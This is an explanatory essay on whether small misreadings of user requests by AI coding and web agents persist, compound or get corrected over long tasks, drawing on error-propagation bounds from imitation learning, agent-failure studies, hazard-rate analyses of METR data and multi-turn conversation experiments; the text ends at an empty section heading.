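# Do small misreadings by AI agents correct themselves or grow over long tasks?

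## What a misreading is and why its fate is disputed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. It has to work out what the person wants from a request that is often short. If it gets that slightly wrong, it may do hundreds of steps of skilful work on the wrong thing. People who build and study agents disagree about what happens to such an error over a long task. Some expect it to grow as the work accumulates, some expect the agent to find evidence of the error and correct it, and some expect its effects to level off.

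### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model puts the user's request into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then generates either a message to the user or a call to a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model generates a message to the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

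A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next step: the request, its own earlier output and the tool results. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt unchanged, so once the agent has written its idea of the task into a plan or code, that idea stays in the context. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote its own summary of the job and worked from that in later turns.

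The full sequence of steps and observations on one task is the agent's trajectory. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the process into one line:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $\tau_{\le t}$ is the trajectory up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action $a_{t+1}$. This notation is a simplification, because in practice the agent has only the user's words and its interpretation of them so far, not the goal itself.

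### Misreadings and execution errors

An agent's reading is its working interpretation of what the user asked for. A misreading, or interpretive error, is a reading that differs from what the user meant, even if the agent then carries it out competently. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a reading, such as a malformed command or faulty code.

A user who runs a web page of popular memes asks a coding agent, "could we paginate?" The user wants numbered pages with links to click, but the agent builds infinite scroll, where more memes load as the visitor nears the bottom. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this real exchange from a collection of 20,574 coding sessions. The user noticed the mismatch at once. Suppose instead that the user had gone to lunch and the agent had kept working.

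Next, the agent works on data loading. Numbered pages need a server that can count the memes and fetch any page on demand. Infinite scroll needs only the memes that come after the last one on the screen, so the agent writes a server function that returns twenty memes and a marker for where the next twenty begin, with no code to count the total. It writes one test that scrolls to the bottom and checks that twenty more memes appear, and another that checks that no meme appears twice. Both pass. Then it updates the documentation to say that the page supports pagination and to explain how to reuse the scrolling component elsewhere. If the user later asks for the same thing on the search results, the agent will find the note and reuse the component.

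By this point the server function, the page, the tests and the documentation all reflect the misreading. More work now depends on it, though it is no more wrong than it was at the start. Anyone who now switches to numbered pages will see the scrolling test fail.

By contrast, an execution error in the same job might be a slip in the server function that makes each batch begin with the last meme of the previous one. The test for duplicates fails, and the agent reads the failure and fixes the line. The agent wrote that test from its own reading of the task, so the test can catch code that departs from that reading, but not the choice of infinite scroll, which is part of it.

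*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines meeting a requirement relative to a set of premises. An agent's premises are what it has taken from the task description and the conclusions it has drawn while working. An implementation meets a requirement *under* some premises if its behaviour satisfies the requirement given those premises. For example, infinite scroll meets the requirement "paginate" under the premise that pagination means loading a list in portions, but not under the premise that pages have numbers. Because the agent checks its choices against its own premises, a misreading can pass every check it runs.

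Published counts of agent errors mostly mix misreadings with other errors. Duan and colleagues list misinterpreted requirements alongside incorrect tool calls. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of 1,184 failed runs, and its largest category, "false premise" at 30.7%, includes unverified assumptions about both the task and the machine the agent is working on. Recovery rates for errors in general therefore don't measure how often agents recover from misreadings, which could be much less often.

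### Why every request leaves something to infer

Could the user have prevented this with a better request? This particular misreading, yes, with two or three more words. Misreadings in general, no.

The argument comes from the study of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, though the agreement doesn't say so. Contracts leave such things out because people can't foresee every circumstance, because thinking and drafting take effort, and because some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously. Sometimes the parties leave a point open on purpose because they expect to know more later. In contracts between people, law and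 custom fill the gaps with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train AI systems, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible, and "could we paginate?" fits that description well. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met an unstated requirement at least 98%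 of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem either, because performance fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more of them. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones presumably handle long instructions better. But the argument from contracts doesn't depend on the model's capability, because it is about what the person writing the request can foresee and put into words.

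An agent can also stop and ask. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of the agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, varying how clearly the instructions stated their intent and target, and found that the agents crossed the bounds of the task in systematic ways. Unclear targets were the main source of actions on the wrong target. So agents do infer, and they are often right, but some long tasks will start from a slightly wrong reading.

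### Three expectations

Some expect misreadings to accumulate, because each step builds on the last. In Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang warn that autonomy brings "the potential for compounding errors". Zhao and colleagues studied failed runs that fit this warning, produced by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on command-line tasks from May 2025 onward. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but half of the runs had made the error that caused the failure by step 7. When that error was a false premise, the later reasoning stayed consistent with it. Laban and Hayashi (2025) found a similar problem in conversations, reporting in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models rely too heavily on assumptions they made early.

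The opposite expectation is that the environment and the user will correct a misreading. Schluntz and Zhang also stress that agents gain "ground truth" from their environment at each step, through tool results and the output of running code. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 made in web and desktop tasks. The agents recovered unaided from 725 of them, typically within two or three steps. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The user can also object, as the owner of the meme page did.

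It is less clear how far this applies to misreadings. One of the recoveries that Duan and colleagues describe began when an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. The next screen makes that kind of mistake obvious, whereas a working infinite scroll gives no sign of a misreading. Even when evidence does appear, agents may not act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and agents acted on that evidence in only seven. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't measure how often evidence prevents one.

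The third expectation is that misreadings settle at a level set by the model's defaults, which are what it tends to assume or do when the request leaves something open. On this view, the agent's behaviour moves toward those defaults and stops there. The agent working on the meme page might add a loading animation and a back-to-top button because the pages it usually builds have them. It would stop adding such features once the page resembled its usual ones.

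Yang and colleagues found some evidence that such defaults exist and are specific to each model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The study tested single replies, so it doesn't show whether a model's behavior settles over a long task. Even if it does, it could settle far from what the user wanted.

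### Two meanings of "compound"

Some of this disagreement comes from two different uses of the word "compound". *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that builds a table early in a data analysis and forgets to filter out deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, and the small error is said to "compound" into inflated results, although the agent made only one mistake. Other people use "compound" for a run in which the agent keeps making new mistakes, each adding to the total.

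In a run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a single misreading persisted for 21 steps before it was discovered. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The mistake came to light only at step 23, when a command returned a message that the folder was not a repository.

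The difference affects how to correct errors. If a single error persists, fixing it takes more work the longer the task runs, but it needs correcting only once, at the source, as long as someone also redoes the work that depends on it. If errors accumulate, a longer task contains more of them, and a check at the start won't catch a mistake at step 200. Wang and colleagues recorded both patterns in their 95 failed runs. In 74 runs, agents kept and reused the faulty belief or plan. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, though in eight of those it lay in the software around the agents. Persistence was the more common pattern in these failures, though Claude, and no human, annotated them.

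The two patterns can also combine, when one misreading causes another. Suppose the user wanted numbered pages but the agent built infinite scroll, and the user later writes, "let people link to a page." The agent has no pages to link to, so it may take "page" to mean the whole list and add a share button. If it had built numbered pages, it would have given each one its own address.

An agent drifts when its behaviour moves further from what the user meant over the course of a task. A misreading that persists without growing is not drift, because the behaviour stays the same distance from the user's meaning.

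### How far, and which way

Whether the distance grows is a separate question from which way the behaviour moves. If thirty of a hundred runs of the pagination request produce numbered pages, the other seventy might fail in different ways, some with infinite scroll, some with a "load more" button and some with one very long page. Or all seventy might produce infinite scroll. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a benchmark that only scores success would give them the same score.

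If the misreadings scatter, a user can find out that the wording was ambiguous by running the request a few times and comparing the results. If they all err in the same direction, the runs will mostly agree, and that agreement will look like confirmation. A second copy of the model brought in to review the work may well share the misreading.

An agent's behaviour can also move far from the request without a consistent direction, through many small errors that point different ways. Or it can lean strongly toward the model's habits from the first step and lean no further after that, in which case a long task ends up no further from the request than a short one.

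## How errors add up with and without recovery

The simplest argument that errors accumulate is a line of arithmetic. Suppose a task has $n$ necessary steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of them right is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes ten steps without error in 90% of runs, and a hundred steps in 37%. Wang and colleagues use this calculation as a baseline and note that at 99% accuracy, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it does so at 693 steps, so an agent that makes a tenth of the errors can work about ten times as long.

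The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every error ruins the task, and that the agent never repairs one. The last two assumptions are often false for execution errors. When the server function for the meme page repeated an item, a test failed and the agent fixed the line.

An agent is unlikely to repair a misreading, because its own tests still pass. The steps also aren't independent chances to misread the request, because an agent that has taken "paginate" to mean infinite scroll doesn't reinterpret the word at each of the next hundred steps. Suppose an agent reads the request correctly 80% of the time and does everything else perfectly. It will succeed in 80% of jobs, whether they take ten steps or a thousand. Treating ten steps as independent 80% chances would wrongly put its success rate at 11%.

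So for misreadings, the exponent should be the number of times the agent has to interpret something, which may be far smaller than the number of steps. A long task can still require several interpretations. If the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and one misreading doesn't make the next more likely, it has a 59% chance of getting five out of five right.

### What one wrong step costs

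Researchers in imitation learning represent the harm an error does as a number, which can be large or small, instead of assuming that every error is fatal. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Language models are first trained in much the same way, to predict the next word of human text, so people apply these results to them.

The number is called recoverability, written here as $m$. Take any situation and any wrong action in it, then let the expert make every later choice. How much worse is the outcome than if the expert had acted throughout? The worst case over all situations and actions is $m$. In the formal definition given by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*,

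$$m = \max_{x,\,a,\,h} \big[\,Q^{*}_h(x, \pi^{*}(x)) - Q^{*}_h(x, a)\,\big]_+$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $Q^*_h(x,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ onward if the first action in situation $x$ is $a$ and the expert chooses all the rest. The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The name is a little confusing, because a *low* $m$ means that errors are easy to recover from.

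Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a bound that uses this quantity. Let $e$ be the rate at which the learner departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations the learner actually gets into, and let $H$ be the number of steps, or horizon. Then

$$\text{expected extra loss} \le m \cdot e \cdot H$$

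The proof starts with the expert in charge of the whole run and hands control to the learner one step at a time. Each of the $H$ handovers changes the action with probability $e$ on average, and a changed action adds at most $m$ to the total loss.

Suppose an agent can lose at most one point per step, with $e = 0.01$ and $H = 100$. If an error affects only the step where it happens, $m = 1$ and the expected loss is at most $1 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 1$ point. If one error can ruin every later step, $m = H = 100$ and the bound is $100 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 100$ points, which is every point in the task. The bound grows in proportion to $H$ in the first case and to $H^2$ in the second.

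The actual loss can be well below the upper bound. The table shows the expected number of lost steps for an agent that errs independently on 1% of steps.

| Steps | Each error costs one step | The first error ruins the rest | Bound with $m = H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

When one error ruins every step after it, doubling the task from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the number of steps lost. This growth has to slow as tasks get longer, because an agent can't lose more steps than the task has.

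By this measure, choosing infinite scroll is a small mistake, because somebody who knew what the user wanted would take over at the next step, delete a few lines and start on numbered pages. But the agent carries on with the same misreading, so most of its later steps also differ from what that person would have done. The damage comes from $e$, which is close to 1 for the rest of the run. If an agent misreads a fifth of its requests in this way and never notices, $e$ averages about 0.2. With $m = 1$, the agent then wastes about a fifth of its work on tasks of any length, so the total waste grows with the length of the task.

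Some misreadings do have a high $m$. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clear out the old accounts," meaning to archive them. If the agent deletes them instead, later steps may not be able to restore them.

### Errors that lead somewhere unfamiliar

The bound above uses the error rate in situations that the learner itself creates. Someone training a policy from demonstrations usually measures a different error rate, the one in the expert's situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much difference this makes. A policy that departs from the expert with probability $e$ on the expert's own path can lose as much as

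$$e \cdot H^2$$

A model trained only on examples of good driving learns what to do in the middle of the road. A small steering error takes it toward the edge, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes more errors.

Ross and colleagues also describe a case, from earlier work on predicting sequences, in which the loss does grow this way. A predictor is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output. If it sees its own previous output instead, it makes about 29 mistakes in a hundred steps by their formula, rather than the one expected at a 1% error rate. Once wrong, it stays wrong until a second slip cancels the first. This is quite close to a misreading, because nearly every later step follows correctly from the one before.

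Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. Then it runs that policy, records the situations the policy gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. This gives the learner examples of how to return from the verge. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a loss of at most about $m \cdot e \cdot H$, where $e$ is now the error of the best policy on all the situations collected. If errors are recoverable, this replaces quadratic growth with linear growth. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it beat earlier approaches on the two games.

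DAgger uses an expert to correct the policy during training, but it doesn't provide one while the agent works for a user. The expert must also know the right action, which for a misreading means knowing what the user meant.

### When length stops mattering

For more than a decade, these results made plain copying look like a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster and colleagues then showed that the dependence on length can vanish. They analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the action the expert took. Language models train with the same loss. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, and a learner with $n$ demonstrations, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

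$$\text{expected extra loss} \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon $H$ doesn't appear.

The loss can still grow with task length if any of three conditions fails. First, the total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer, as it does when a run gets a single grade at the end. If each step earns its own point, the total reward $R$ equals the number of steps $H$, and the loss is again linear in task length. Second, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, because otherwise the number of possible policies grows with the length of the task. Third, the set of policies must include the expert's.

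The proof looks at whole runs. The learner and the expert pass through exactly the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree *somewhere* in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The loss can't exceed $R$ times that chance. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step, which doesn't show how the errors are distributed over runs. With a 1% error rate over a hundred steps, one agent might make an error in 63% of its runs, if the errors are independent, while another might be wrong from beginning to end in 1% of its runs. If each run gets a single grade, the second agent does much better.

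In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator didn't fall significantly further behind the expert as the task got longer. It did in a language task, where a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex for longer strings of brackets.

For language agents, the doubtful condition is that the learner can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it fails. They measured the gap between models by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Even if the best available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, ordinary next-token training can produce a model whose gap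 is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, which grows with length until it reaches a ceiling. A different method could avoid this growth in principle, but they proved that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do so. They also proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one simple class of models.

Such a mismatch can arise when an expert acts on information that the learner doesn't see. A user's unstated intention seems to be such information. Someone who knew that the owner of the meme page wanted numbered pages would act differently on the same three-word request than someone who didn't, and no policy that sees only the context can copy both. So the result that length stops mattering is weakest where misreadings arise.

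Errors can also grow much faster than quadratically. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems such as robots, where an action is a quantity like a force. They assumed that the expert is smooth and predictable and that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Even under these favorable conditions, they found problems on which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$.

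The construction uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. A policy that copies the expert well enough will destabilise one of them, and from then on each step multiplies the deviation. If the deviation grows by 5% a step, it is about 130 times as large after a hundred steps. In one simulation, sending no control signal eventually did better than every learned policy, because the errors, though larger at first, didn't accumulate.

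A policy can avoid exponential growth in errors by committing to several actions at a time or by choosing actions with a more complex kind of randomness. Demonstrations that cover enough different situations also help. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations works in general. An agent that writes text and runs commands chooses from a finite set of tokens, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that in this setting errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. Their result is therefore a poor basis for predicting that small misreadings by language agents will grow exponentially.

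### A model that includes recovery

None of these bounds follows an agent that makes an error, notices it a few steps later and puts it right. Wang and colleagues offer a small model that does. At each step a run is on track, contaminated or failed. An on-track run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run gets back on track with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $C_t$, $X_t$ and $F_t$ are the shares of runs that are on track, contaminated and failed after step $t$, the shares one step later are

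$$C_{t+1} = (1-q)\,C_t + r\,X_t$$

$$X_{t+1} = q\,C_t + (1-r-b)\,X_t$$

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + b\,X_t$$

Wang and colleagues chose $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$ for illustration, without fitting them to data. They compared no recovery with a recovery rate of 0.25. The table adds some recovery rates in between and the average number of steps before a run fails.

| Recovery rate $r$ | On track at step 100 | Contaminated | Failed | Average steps to failure |
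|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% | 53 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 69% | 87 |
| 0.10 | 36% | 8% | 56% | 120 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 36% | 220 |
| 0.50 | 73% | 4% | 23% | 387 |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row. The last column follows from a short calculation:

$$\text{average steps to failure} = \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{r}{qb}$$

The first two terms are the average wait for an error and the average wait for an unrepaired error to become fatal. The third is the time that recovery adds. It equals the average number of recoveries before a fatal error, $r/b$, times the average wait between errors, $1/q$. At $r = 0.25$, the agent recovers five times on average before it fails.

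Even slow recovery can help about as much as halving the error rate. At the original error rate, adding a 5% chance of recovery per step leaves 23% of runs on track at step 100, compared with 22% when the error rate is halved and there is no recovery.

The numbers are different for a misreading. The working infinite scroll never crashes, so $b$ is close to zero, and the run ends contaminated rather than failed, with the agent reporting success. The run also begins contaminated, because the reading was wrong from the start. If the agent makes no further errors, the chance that the misreading is still in place after $n$ steps is $(1-r)^n$. This has the same form as $p^n$, but here a longer task helps because it gives the agent more chances to notice the mistake. If $r$ is 1% per step, 37% of misreadings survive a hundred steps, compared with 90% if $r$ is 0.1%.

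This calculation assumes that $r$ stays constant, which is doubtful. If each step adds code and notes that agree with the misreading, $r$ could fall over the task. The rate of new errors may also change. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks produce more failed edits, which could explain some of that difference. However, experiments that plant errors in a model's context also find self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own.

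Agents that recover from only some of their errors seem to do no better than agents that recover from none. Duan and colleagues looked at 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those where they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some. These are associations, and recovery may not explain the whole difference, because difficult tasks probably produce both more errors and fewer recoveries.

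### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

These models predict different trends in the *hazard rate*, the chance that a run that hasn't failed yet will fail at the next moment. The rate stays constant under $p^n$, rises if errors make further errors more likely, and falls if most of the risk is in the first few decisions.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for the pattern in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured or estimated how long each would take a person. It then calculated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failure for each minute of human work, fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Under this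 model, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was 59 minutes of human work, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.2% per minute.

If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It should reach 80% success on tasks about a third that long, and 99% on tasks about one seventieth that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% at 15 minutes, a quarter of its half-life, and Ord considered the gap between a quarter and the predicted third to be within the margin of error.

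Ord took this as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak, because recovery can lower the hazard rate and still leave it constant. In the three-state model with $r = 0.25$, the agent recovers from 83% of its errors before they become fatal, yet after the first few steps its hazard rate is constant at about 0.5% per step.

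In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $s$ sets the time scale. If $k = 1$ the hazard rate is constant, if $k$ is below 1 it falls, and if $k$ is above 1 it rises. Every model had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. With $k = 0.6$, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its half-life, where a constant rate predicts 25%. It does worse on short tasks.

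That would be good news for long tasks, and early misreadings would produce the same pattern. They would make some runs fail at the start, and the runs that began with the right reading would be past the most dangerous point. Ord was cautious about how much to conclude from the fit. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves' estimates of the task length an agent can handle with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

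### Why a curve across tasks can mislead

A deeper problem is that METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, rather than following one task as it gets longer. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant risk of failure of 1% per minute and the other half a constant risk of 10%. The agent then succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of twenty-minute tasks, 34% of forty-minute tasks and 22% of eighty-minute tasks. The risk calculated from these averages alone falls from 4.7% per minute over the first ten minutes to 1.1% between minutes 40 and 80, even though it stays constant within each task. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the longer 10% tasks, so almost all the remaining successes come from the 1% tasks.

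Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026; separate from Zhao and colleagues' study of failed runs) shows that if tasks differ in hidden difficulty, a fitted Weibull $k$ of 0.6 means only that $k$ *within* tasks is at least 0.6. It could be 0.6, 1 or 2, and more data of the same kind wouldn't determine which. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard rate ($k = 1$) on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted $k$ was 0.53. So the falling hazard rate that convinced Ord could come entirely from the mix of tasks.

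Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk of failure per minute changes within a task. In the example above, an agent that runs a twenty-minute task twice succeeds both times in 34% of cases, which is also its success rate on a single forty-minute task. The two rates match when risk per minute is constant, because two twenty-minute runs then carry as much total risk as one forty-minute run. If risk rises within a task, the second half of a forty-minute run is riskier than the first, so a single run matches the two-run success rate at less than forty minutes. If risk falls, the matching run is longer than forty minutes.

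Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older release, the five strongest models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all showed evidence against a falling rate. This held even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, to avoid counting runs that might agree because of a shared technical fault rather than the task. In the newer release, Zhao could make the same comparison for five leading models, and three showed evidence against a falling rate. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of ten models did.

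The evidence for a rising hazard rate depends on the data set. It also depends on the assumption that a twenty-minute task is like the first twenty minutes of a forty-minute one, which METR's data can't test. If longer tasks are harder for agents than human completion times suggest, the same numbers could appear even if one error didn't make the next more likely. Zhao proposes running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths, and planting errors to see what happens next.

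Such experiments would also have to separate misreadings from difficulty. If a task's wording leads an agent to misread it the same way in every run, every run fails, and the task looks hard in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs in which 83% of the sets contained only successes or only failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Differences in difficulty could explain this agreement, and METR's tasks, which a program can score automatically, probably leave less to interpret than a request like "could we paginate?" But a misreading shared by all runs would also increase the agreement, and neither a half-life nor a hazard rate would reveal it.

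## Why an early assumption outlasts later information

An agent that misreads a request sometimes receives the missing information later. To test whether a model then drops its assumption, experimenters withhold part of an instruction and supply it a few messages later. In May 2025, Laban and Hayashi ran the test that most later work builds on.

### One instruction in pieces

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces. In one maths problem, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Four more pieces say that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

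GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, and nobody told it that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left.

The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling programming interfaces, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Researchers tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Laban and Hayashi summarise the result as a fall from 90% to 65%. Averaged over all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower than with the complete instruction.

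When the models got the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording didn't cause the drop. Splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to lower the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But neither model's score fell on a translation task that supplied two sentences at a time, where new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones.

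Most of the loss was in reliability. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each setting. Its score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile) more than doubled to about 50 points. So a model that failed a conversation could often have succeeded on another try. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum still left a gap of about 30 points.

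### From a gap to a guess to an answer

Suppose a user tells a model everything about the snowballs except that they melt. The model assumes that they don't, divides 60 by 20 and answers three hours. Then the user mentions the melting. The model should start again, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and so needs five hours. A model that builds on its earlier answer might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. This calculation uses the new information but keeps the three-hour figure, which was right only if nothing melted.

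Laban and Hayashi print a real conversation that went wrong in a similar way. The user wanted a total calorie count, but Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four irrelevant pastries. It correctly interpreted the facts the user then supplied, but it also kept revising the details it had made up. By the end it had dropped the request for a total and gave only the calories for the mini blueberry muffins. The correct answer was 85,000.

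The wider data fit this pattern. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answers also got longer with each attempt. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. These are correlations, though, and some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder.

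Restating the instruction gives stronger evidence. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| The same pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

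The final message in the last row contains all the information in the second row's single message. The main difference is that it follows an earlier conversation, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower there, even though it had an extra attempt. Repeating everything at the end also isn't practical, because a real user doesn't know which turn will be the last.

### Taking out the model's own replies

The conversation before that final message contains both the user's fragments and the model's replies. To find out how much harm the replies do, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. They kept the user's messages. They tested five models, including two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

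Removing the model's replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 conversations. This recovered only a modest part of the loss from splitting the instruction, which had lowered scores by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to programming interfaces but fell by 0.133 for Python, presumably because the model had lost a useful draft.

On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Results vary so much between runs that some of these would have changed anyway, so the net gain of 108 conversations out of 1,924 is a better measure of the effect. Having less text to read doesn't explain the gain, because filler as long as the original replies worked equally well in a smaller sample.

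Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Blanking at least one reply improved the score in 63.7% of them. This figure overstates the effect, because each conversation offered about six replies to try and some improvements will have been luck. When they repeated 60 of the strongest interventions twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Blanking a reply usually made no difference, and blanking early ones helped only slightly more than blanking late ones. So a wrong assumption can do damage whether the model writes it early or late in the conversation.

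### Unreliable models or misunderstood users?

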